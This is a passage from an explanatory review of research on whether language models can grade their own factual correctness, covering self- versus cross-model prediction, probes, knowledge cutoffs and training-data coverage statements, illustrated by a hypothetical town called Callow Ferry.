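The method still needs some outside labels, in this case for about 250 people's biographies. The researchers describe the probe's outputs as the model's internal beliefs, but they trained the probe on claims that other software had checked against reference texts. The method also depends on the probe's accuracy. If the probe classifies a false claim as true, such as the one about Callow Ferry's engineer, that claim stays in the training data, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to repeat it.

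## Whether a model grades itself better than another model would

A trained grader may have learned something about one particular model, or only which questions are hard for models in general. The experiments by Kapoor and colleagues suggested that a fair part of the skill is recognising hard questions. A model may also have privileged access, which means information about its own correctness that an outside model lacks. If it uses that information to grade itself, it should predict its own successes better than an equally able outside model does.

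The outsider has to be equally able because a stronger model can grade well just by knowing more.

### What an outsider can learn

Suppose a grader correctly predicts that a model will get the bridge's date wrong. The grader may have learned that every model struggles with dates from small towns, or that this model has done badly on bridges and well on railways in the past. Or it may be using a signal inside the model as the model reads the question, such as no year standing out from the others. An outside model can learn the first two things just as well, so only the internal signal would give the model an advantage in grading itself.

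*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual test, which gives both graders the same evidence. Researchers record one model's behaviour, then train both that model and a second model on the record. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour in new cases better than the second model can.

### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design. They trained model A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each model then learned to predict P(IK) from its own results on trivia questions.

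The models got many of the same questions right, so the researchers looked at the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

| Test questions | Mean prediction by A | Mean prediction by B |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

The gap is small, at 5.5 percentage points of predicted probability for A and 6.8 for B. Kadavath and colleagues summarise it as around 6%, which doesn't mean that either model predicted its successes 6% more accurately. Both models' average predictions were below one half even for the questions they had answered correctly.

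Each model gave the higher average P(IK) to the questions it had answered correctly itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given the higher average to the same group of questions. But each model had trained on its own results, so B could have learned from them that it is good at questions about film stars, for example. Model A could have learned the same thing about B from B's results.

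In a second experiment, the researchers tested this by training each model on A's results and, separately, on B's. The table gives the AUROC of each combination.

| Model trained as grader | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

On A's results the two graders tied, and on B's results B was ahead by 0.026. One possible reason is that B makes a slightly better grader of any model. To allow for this, we can compare the two self-predictions with the two cross-predictions:

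$$S = \frac{(A \to A) + (B \to B) - (A \to B) - (B \to A)}{2}$$

Here *A* → *B* is the AUROC when A predicts B's results. If one model is better at grading in general, it raises one self-prediction and one cross-prediction by the same amount, so the effect cancels out. Any difference in how predictable the two sets of results are also cancels out. The remainder is the advantage of predicting oneself, which is 0.013 for these two models. With only one pair of models, that could easily be chance.

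### Llama and Qwen predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the crossed test on much larger models. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answered MMLU exam questions, and each model then trained on about 10,000 marked examples of its own results or the other model's. The grader saw only the question in one version of the test and both the question and the answer in the other.

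Llama and Qwen each made yes-or-no predictions, from the question, of whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions had an accuracy of 77.6%, and Qwen's had an accuracy of 78.2%. Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a grader that always said "yes" would have scored about the same. These accuracies therefore don't show whether either grader had learned anything, and the AUROC is more informative.

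| Grader | Model it predicts | AUROC from the question | AUROC with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen graded both models' answers better than Llama did. Its largest lead was 0.087, on Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen answering more of the exam questions correctly itself, with a score of 83.5%. They conclude that choosing a stronger grader matters more than having a model grade its own answers.

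Correcting for general strength changes the results slightly. The table shows the corrected results for every crossed pair of trained graders for which the two studies report all four AUROCs.

| Pair | *S* from the question | *S* with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models A and B of Kadavath and colleagues, trivia | 0.013 | not tested |
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 0.013 | −0.017 |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.009 | −0.014 |
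| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 0.005 | not reported |

When the graders saw only the question, self-prediction had a small advantage in all four pairs. No single pair is strong evidence, because a difference of 0.01 can arise between runs of the same experiment. Xiao and colleagues report two AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself from the question, 0.719 and 0.730. Their conclusion that models have "little to no" privileged information is fair, but the figures are also consistent with a very slight advantage.

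When the graders saw the answer, self-prediction did worse. This fits the earlier finding that models have more trouble grading their own answers. Xiao and colleagues also had five small models predict one another's correctness without training. Qwen3-8B predicted every model's correctness with the highest AUROC, and its lowest AUROC, 0.794, was for predicting its own correctness.

Models seem to approve their own answers more because the answers look plausible than because they wrote them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), researchers gave a model wrong answers that it had not written and called them a candidate's answers. The model changed 75% of the answers that were hardest to recognise as wrong, 93% of the easier ones, and 99% of those unrelated to the question. Its strong tendency to approve its own answers disappeared when the answer it was shown was clearly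 wrong.

### One grader for many models

If other models can grade a model's answers as well as it can, one grader could serve many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on marked answers from eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each example named the model that gave the answer. This grader's AUROC on MMLU averaged 0.866 across the eight models, compared with 0.825 for graders each trained on one model's results.

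A copy of Qwen3-8B whose training included the mistakes of seven other models judged Qwen3-8B's answers better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835.

Some of the gain may come from more data, because the combined grader was trained on eight times as many examples. Its training data also included eight different answers to each question, which makes it easier to learn what a wrong answer to that kind of question looks like. Xiao and colleagues found that the combined grader stayed ahead when they removed the limit on training time, but this doesn't rule out the effect of extra data, because longer training doesn't give the single-model graders new examples.

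Other results also suggest that the grader learned mostly about questions and answers, and only a little about particular models:

- From the question alone, it was two points more accurate than the single-model graders. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so one model's failures help to predict another's.
- In a version that saw only the chosen option, removing the name of the answering model lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. A single-model grader scored 0.810.
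- On Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never seen, it scored 0.876. A grader trained on Phi-3-mini's own results scored 0.853.

The grader adapted less well to new questions than to new models. On TriviaQA, its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a grader trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trained grader. Adjusting its grades using 5% of the TriviaQA examples reduced the error to 0.031.

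So someone who has paid to have a few thousand local-history answers checked can keep using them after switching to another model, because the old model's mistakes should still help train a grader for the new one.

### Questions on which the models disagree

Averages over all questions could hide privileged access. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and that both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 30. A grader that has the second model's results, but no information about the first, could predict that the first model gets the same questions right. It would be correct on 80 of the 100 questions, with an AUROC of 0.79, but wrong on all 20 questions where the models differ.

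Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether this kind of overlap explains the earlier results, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. They trained probes to predict a model's success from internal activity at the end of the question, rather than asking the model for a grade. One probe read the activity of the model itself, and others read the activity of outside models as they processed the same question. All the probes were trained on the results of the model being predicted.

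On the full test sets, Llama and Qwen had no advantage in predicting themselves. Gemma had a small advantage on factual questions, but its activity was usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models. This suggests that Gemma's activity is more informative in general.

The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, meaning that both were right or both were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on the remaining questions. They didn't retrain the probes, because on these questions one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, and a new probe could have exploited that.

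On the factual questions, the self-probe beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and question set. The paper puts this advantage at about 5% without spelling out the unit. The figure fits the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the self-probe covers:

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{outside}}{1 - \text{outside}}$$

In a second analysis, which added the larger Qwen-3-32B as an outsider, this share ranged from 3% to 7% for the three original models. The difference in AUROC was only 0.015 to 0.034 but remained statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations.

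These two figures also imply an AUROC for each probe. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a lead of 0.034 that covers 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. Across the nine combinations, the same calculation gives self-probe AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on the full test sets. Privileged information does give self-probes an advantage on the questions where the models disagree, but they are still barely better than chance on those questions.

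Averaging over layers somewhat understates the self-probes' advantage, because the early layers show none. The advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew from there, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving a fact. At the best layers the advantage was 0.03 to 0.08, but the self-probes still reached only about 0.53 to 0.59.

The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about the outside model's own success misleads it on these questions, as in the example with 100 questions. A consistent gap is still evidence of model-specific information, since without such information both probes would rely on the same clues about difficulty. But the size of the gap doesn't measure how much a user would gain by choosing self-grading.

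There was no such advantage in maths. On one set of school maths problems, the outside probes were often clearly better, though the models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of them. This difference between subjects makes sense because any capable model can recognise that a maths problem has many steps, but a question about Callow Ferry contains no clue to whether a particular model was trained on the county's web page.

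### How both findings can be right

The findings of Xiao and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that when the test includes every question, another model can predict whether a model is right about as well as the model itself can. The two models succeed or fail together on most questions, so a signal that predicts whether one will be right also works for the other. A model can therefore have privileged information about its own correctness that adds nothing to the overall score. MMLU also includes a lot of maths, where Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage for self-grading even on questions where the models disagreed.

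Xiao and colleagues' results show that, for grading a whole list of claims, another equally strong model is about as good as the model itself, and a stronger one is often better. The results don't rule out privileged access. Even with an average advantage near zero, a model might have a small advantage on some questions, or hold useful information that this kind of fine-tuning fails to bring out.

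A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train on answers already marked right or wrong. Ashuach and colleagues' results show that a model's activity contains information about whether its answers are right, but they can't show that the model is able to report on itself. That information may not affect the "85%" a model writes after a date.

Users also can't pick out the disputed questions in advance, because that requires knowing which model is right. But if two models give different dates for the bridge, users can see that at least one date is wrong. Asking a second model the same question can therefore warn them of errors that even good self-grading may miss, particularly errors that the first model repeats every time.

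### Signals for familiar names

A model grading its own answers could draw on whether it recognises the name in a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition inside Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can identify, such as a topic or a tone.

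The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine" activated known-name features, while the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine" activated unknown-name features. The most general features were in the middle layers.

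Artificially strengthening these features changed what the model did. With a stronger unknown-name feature, the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known player. With a stronger known-name feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown. Later layers need to attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and the unknown-name feature seems to work by reducing that attention.

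The features could almost completely control refusals, but they had much less influence on whether the model said it knew someone. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and asked the same about other names. The model leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know. Strengthening the features moved its reply in the expected direction, but only slightly.

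Recognising a name is also different from knowing a fact about it. The model will probably recognise the name of the engineer of Callow Ferry's bridge, and could rate the false claim about him as more likely to be true because of that. Still, familiarity explains a lot of what probes detect. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, something like "This text discusses Callow Ferry and bridge," and the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the three factual question sets.

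Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In a 2-billion-parameter chat model, it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responded to phrases about missing information, such as a statement in a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model may be reusing a general concept of the unknown.

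### Predicting success before the answer exists

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a very simple probe that works on any question. They recorded the internal activity of six open models at the last token of each trivia question, before the models had written anything. They averaged this activity over the questions that a model went on to answer correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and over those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The difference gives a direction:

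$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

For a new question with activity *h*, the score is how far the activity lies along that direction, starting from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

About 160 marked questions were enough to find a fairly reliable direction. The researchers compared the probe with the models' stated confidence and with a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text. They trained both the probe and the classifier on TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models.

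| Questions | Probe | Classifier on the question's text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

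On trivia itself, the classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so someone could predict most of these successes without looking inside the model. The probe did better on cities and birth years, which suggests the classifier had learned patterns specific to trivia questions. Neither method was much use on school maths.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the better transfer as evidence of a signal specific to the model. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because it used a summary of the question's text rather than another equally able model. Another language model would also find "Albert Einstein" familiar and an obscure wrestler unfamiliar, and the study didn't test whether that model's activity would predict success just as well. Ashuach and colleagues' results on their full test sets suggest that it often would.

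The comparison with stated confidence is more useful for self-grading. On TriviaQA, the probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.580 for the model's stated confidence. The network contained information about whether its answers were correct, but its stated confidence mostly didn't reflect it.

When models replied "I don't know" without being told that they could, their internal activity tended to score low on the probe, below the scores for ordinary wrong answers. Some of this signal may therefore influence whether a model answers. The signal is not reliable, though. Mistral 7B scored high before it gave a birth year for A. A. Milne that was off by ten years.

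### Training models to predict themselves

The best evidence that training can teach a model to report internal information comes from research outside factual grading. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict small details of their own replies. For example, a model might see the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and have to give the second character of the country it would add, without first writing the country. If it would have written "Togo", the right prediction is "o".

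Each model trained on 30,000 such examples of its own behaviour, and other models trained on the same examples to predict it. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

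The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any examples of predictions. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by internally working out its reply and then reading off the detail. This would also explain their negative results. The models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, and they could hardly work out a long reply in a single step. Training also did not consistently improve their performance on broader tests of self-knowledge.

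The advantage also disappeared for some short replies. Asked to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. In 2026, *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

Grading a fact is harder than any of these tasks in one respect, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model's reply. If a model can internally work out that it would answer "1871" when asked about the bridge, it has all it needs to predict the second character, but not enough to determine whether the bridge opened in 1871. Binder and colleagues also distinguish correctness from the details they asked about, which depend only on the model's reply.

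Working out its own answer could still help a model detect that it gives several years about the same probability. That would be information, unavailable to another model, about an error that came from sampling. For the false claim about the engineer, the same process would produce the same wrong birthplace with high confidence.

A more direct test would combine the designs by training two equally strong models on both sets of results, then comparing the confidence they state on factual questions that only one of them answers correctly. If each model still predicted its own results better than the other model did, some of the information the probes detect would be influencing the grades.

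## Training on statements about what the training data covers

A developer who can't mark thousands of answers might take the easier approach of adding sentences to the training text that describe what the text covers. One such coverage statement is "the training data contains detailed records of railway closures and almost nothing on street markets". When someone later asks about Callow Ferry's Thursday market, the model could recall this statement and give its answer a low grade.

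The most familiar statement about what a model's training data covers is its knowledge cutoff, the date at which the data ends. Many developers publish one, and chat models usually give a date when asked. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a tutorial for users, says more broadly that models are reliable on subjects that come up often and weak on rare, recent or niche ones.

A single statement about what the training data covers applies to thousands of questions, and nobody has to grade any answers. But the model still has to recall the statement and use it.

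### The objection

1. The model learns a coverage statement in the same way as any other fact in its training text.
2. It may later recall the statement correctly, recall it wrongly, or fail to recall it.
3. Anyone who relies on the recalled statement therefore needs to know how likely it is to be correct.
4. This is the original question again, now about the statement instead of the bridge.
5. A second statement, about how well the model recalls coverage statements, would need a grade for the same reason.

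The argument shows that coverage statements can't be a model's only source of self-knowledge, but they can still be useful. A coverage statement is a good clue if the model recalls it much more reliably than the facts it describes.

Training on such statements could plausibly work for a cutoff date, which a developer can repeat thousands of times. It is less plausible for Callow Ferry's bridge, and a developer willing to repeat a sentence about how well the data covers the bridge could repeat its opening date instead. A developer can't make that substitution when the statement is that something is missing, but no one could list everything a training set leaves out.

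### A thousand questions

Suppose the training data covers 600 of 1,000 questions. The model gets 75% of those right and 10% of the other 400, so it has 490 right answers and 510 wrong ones. If the model can identify exactly which questions the data covers, it can give its answers to those a high grade and the rest a low one. The high grades then go to 450 of the 490 right answers (92%) and 150 of the 510 wrong ones (29%). With only two grades, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between these shares, or 0.81.

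Now suppose the model recalls coverage correctly for only a share *r* of the questions, and its errors are independent of everything else. The difference between the two shares shrinks by a factor of 2*r* − 1:

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + 0.312\,(2r - 1)$$

| Coverage recalled correctly | Answers with a high grade | Share of those that are right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 580 | 71% | 0.75 |
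| 70% | 540 | 61% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 500 | 49% | 0.50 |

If the model recalls coverage correctly only 70% of the time, most of the benefit is gone. Assuming independent errors is also generous, because a model may tend to treat everything as covered. If it is correct about coverage for 90% of the covered questions and 40% of the others, it is still right 70% of the time, but the AUROC drops to 0.59.

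The example also shows why the model's recall of coverage needs its own grade. Suppose the 70% is an average of 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the other half. A model that can tell the halves apart can give a middle grade to the questions in the 50% half, which raises the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.69. But the coverage statements don't give the model a way to tell which of its memories of coverage are reliable.

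Running this test on a real model requires knowing what is in its training data. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) made this possible on a small scale by sorting a set of questions according to the fully open training data of nanochat, a family of small models.

### How well models recall their cutoff

Cutoff dates provide the best evidence on step 2. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compares the cutoffs that developers publish with the dates that the models give. Of the 23 listed models with a published cutoff, six gave the same month as the developer and 17 gave an earlier date. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, almost three years before its published cutoff of July 2024, and Grok-4's date was about a year early.

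If these errors were random, some of the dates should have been too late. A more likely cause is text about older models. GPT-3.5's cutoff was September 2021, and web pages about cutoffs that are old enough to be in a model's training data are usually about its predecessors. Coverage statements would have the same problem if they spread online, because "the training data" in one model's statement would refer to different data once another model had learned it.

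A model can also make up claims about its training data. The blog post *Training is hard* (2023) recounts that Google's Bard, when asked about its training, answered that the data included internal Gmail. Google denied this.

If a developer puts the coverage statement in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall it. But the model may still not have retained what the data contains, the statement may be too general to settle a particular claim, and the statement may not affect the model's answers.

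### Data seen is not data retained

An accurate statement about the training data can still be misleading about the model. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They calculated accuracy on the 1,340 facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Random guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

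Llama-3.3-70B has a published cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy on economic figures fell to chance for dates after mid-2021. It still claimed to know the figures for dates up to early 2023. On Pęzik and colleagues' questions about news events, the same model did well until February 2023 and had its last sharp drop in September 2023. Both results could be right, because a major news event appears in many more articles than one month's exchange rate. No single date describes what this model retained. For GPT-5, the measured end of its economic knowledge matched its published cutoff of September 2024.

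A model can also make the opposite error and deny knowing things it knows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff can be a few months later than the published one. It describes a model that denied knowing about any events from November 2023 onward, consistent with its stated cutoff. Such a denial may be a learned habit that has little to do with what the model can answer.

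Refusals can also make a model appear to have lost knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 2 and found that Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, almost two years before its published cutoff. They suggest its training data was thinner after that date, but its refusal rate also rose, from 29% to 47%. If refusals scored 0, as the marking scheme implies, the answers it did attempt averaged about 1.75 both before and after February 2023. More frequent refusals could therefore explain the whole drop, and we can't tell from the scores how many of the refused questions the model would have got right. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall world events, reports a similar pattern for Sabiá-3, which refused unusually often even on events before its published cutoff.

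### A general statement does not settle a particular claim

In the example with 1,000 questions, a model that knows exactly which questions the data covers still gives the same high grade to 450 right answers and 150 wrong ones. In about a third of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both answers get the same grade because the data covers both questions or neither. A statement that the data includes detailed records of Callow Ferry can't help anyone choose between 1871 and 1874.

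A general belief can also be badly wrong about particular facts. Qian and colleagues asked models to choose a value from a list and, in a separate prompt, to choose again and say whether they knew the value or were guessing. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of the share prices but picked the right one from four options 59% of the time. For example, it picked the correct closing price for Chevron in January 2006, $59.38, but marked it as a guess. The model may have applied a general rule that it doesn't know exact share prices, although the experiment can't show that it did.

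The paper contrasts GPT-5's overall accuracy of 76% with the 38% of facts it claimed to know, but the 38% figure includes facts that the accuracy figure leaves out. The paper's breakdown implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340 facts used to measure accuracy, which is still much less than it knew.

Qian and colleagues asked whether researchers can test a model's forecasts on past events by keeping only the facts it claims not to know. This doesn't work for GPT-5, which was right on 61% of the facts it claimed not to know. Its claims are more useful to someone who wants reliable facts, because it was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a value. Keeping only those answers would raise accuracy from 76% to 95%, but it would discard about 44% of the right answers.

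These claims also contain information that a cutoff date doesn't, since a cutoff date alone would treat all facts from the same period alike. Among facts from the same period, GPT-5 was 18 percentage points more accurate on those it claimed to know than on the rest, and the gap for GPT-4o was 39 points. Some of this difference may come from broad differences between kinds of fact, such as share prices and interest rates.

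### A recalled statement need not affect the next answer

A model could recall that its training data contains almost nothing on Callow Ferry and still give the bridge's date a grade of 0.9, because ordinary training doesn't force the two outputs to agree.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, provide a clear example of this separation. They measured a model's current year in two ways. One was to ask for it. The other was to have the model continue "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and find the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one.

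The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt giving a different current year, and tried every year from 1900 to 2250. A one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with such sentences in its prompts gave the new year in 94.6% of cases when asked, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. The year its tenses implied always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

Changing the training text is closer to the coverage proposal. When the researchers shifted every year in the fine-tuning data by a fixed amount, the model's stated year came within one year of the target in all eight tests, but the year implied by its verbs matched it exactly in only one. With a target of 2223, the model gave 2223 when asked, but its verbs still implied 2022. Editing the weights that link years to verb tenses changed the verbs but left the stated year almost unchanged.

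The strength of the separation varies between models. With Qwen3.5-27B, the sentence in the prompt changed the stated year every time and the verbs in 53% of cases. The experiment also tested grammar, not confidence in facts. It shows that a statement can fail to affect related output, but not how often a coverage statement would fail to affect a grade.

Qian and colleagues found a similar separation between a model's factual answers and how it describes them. When they told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before the one in question, its claims to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

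### Do models know how much they know?

Other research suggests that a model can learn the extent of its knowledge without being trained on a statement about it. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on the diaries of invented people. Each person had one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document. The researchers then asked a model to recall all of one person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no errors.

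The training data included the questions and full answers for 90% of the people it covered, to teach the model the task. For the other 10%, it included the entries but no complete list of them and no sentence saying how many there were.

With 32,000 diarists, OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, got 91.9% of the test questions right. Pythia-70M got 21.6%, and the smallest Flan-T5 model got 13.1%. Because each number of entries from one to eight was equally common, a model that had memorised every entry but guessed how many to give would get 12.5%. The smallest Flan-T5 model seems to have done almost exactly that. When all of a person's entries were in one document, every Flan-T5 model was nearly perfect. In all three families, large enough models with enough data learned to give the right number of entries.

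OPT-125M stopped at the right entry for people whose total was never stated in its training data. This counts against the assumption that a model needs such statements to learn what its data covers. The model may have stored the total in some form, or it may have stopped because it had no sixth entry to recall. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

This task is very different from one involving facts about a small town such as Callow Ferry, though. The diary entries were numbered, and the researchers repeated the training until the models had memorised them. Facts about Callow Ferry have no numbers, so there is no obvious sign that a model has reached the last one. Prato and colleagues caution that success on these diaries doesn't mean a model can judge how much it knows about any topic. They also didn't test whether the models could still do anything else.

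### Training a model to name its sources

A coverage statement can be more specific and name the document that contains a fact. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to name the source document with each answer. They wrote 100,000 documents of facts about invented people and gave each document a code. The model first trained on all the documents with their codes. The researchers then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and name the source, and tested it on the other half.

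The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. Among those correct answers, its first choice of source was right 47.3% of the time. That is far above chance with so many documents, but in slightly more than half of these cases the model recalled the fact and not its source. This is the problem described in step 2 of the objection, that a memory about the data can be less reliable than a memory of the fact itself.

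The codes included parts of the surnames in each document, which could have made the task easier. With random eight-digit codes, the model still named the right source for 39.8% of its correct answers, so surnames can explain only a little of the result.

Putting a single code at the start or end of a training document worked poorly, probably because the model linked the code to the document as a whole and not to each fact. Repeating the code after every sentence worked, but it made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative with less overhead was to put the code once at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document before naming the code.

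The model also had to be trained on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not the sources it cited. If the same holds for coverage statements, a single sentence such as "the data contains detailed records of Callow Ferry" would do little to help the model connect the bridge's date with those records.

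Khalifa and colleagues don't report whether the model named sources less reliably when its answer was wrong, so their results don't show whether source naming would help a grader. A person who has the training data can look up the named source. Other methods don't rely on the model's memory of its sources. In *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyurek, Bolukbasi and colleagues test ways to identify which training examples taught a model a fact. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes models that quote from search results included in their prompt.

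### Where the regress can stop

A model can answer "I don't know" on two grounds. It can infer from its knowledge of the world that it couldn't have the answer. For example, it can decline a question about who will be mayor of Callow Ferry in 2080 just by knowing that 2080 is in the future. It can also respond to its own uncertainty. The county records give the year the station closed, so that question has an answer, but the model can't infer from its knowledge of the world whether it has retained that answer. If its probability is spread over several years, it can learn to treat the spread as a sign that it doesn't know.

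Coverage statements help with the inference, and they work best for limits that are broad and easy to repeat, such as a cutoff date or a language missing from the data. In Pęzik and colleagues' test, GPT-4o refused 99% of questions about events after its measured cutoff. It refused about 15% of questions about earlier events, assuming the questions were spread evenly over time.

A model can even learn from ordinary text roughly when its data ends. Van Adrichem and colleagues used verb tense to infer the year the data ended for 13 models that had only been pretrained, and were off by an average of ten months. The method of *Dated Data* (2024), which measures how well a model predicts documents from different dates, was off by 2.7 years on the same models.

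A model's uncertainty is different because it arises as the model produces an answer, for example as a spread of probability over several years, so there is no second recalled fact to grade. Training can link the model's reply to this signal by using labels based on the model's own answers, as in P(IK). These labels also avoid the three gaps because they record what the model retained and apply to a particular question, and the training changes the reply itself.

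The signal can still be wrong, as it would be for the false claim about the bridge's engineer, and someone has to compare it with marked answers to find out how often. The regress therefore ends with an outside check rather than deeper self-knowledge. Each kind of fact may not need its own training, though, because *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reports that accuracy gains from fine-tuning on one subject could carry over to others.

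Developers could also combine the two approaches by measuring how often the model is right on each topic and putting the results in the grader's prompt, so that the grader doesn't have to recall them. In the example with 1,000 questions, this would give an AUROC of 0.81. If the model's own uncertainty then ranked the answers within each group with an AUROC of 0.7, the overall AUROC would rise to 0.88.
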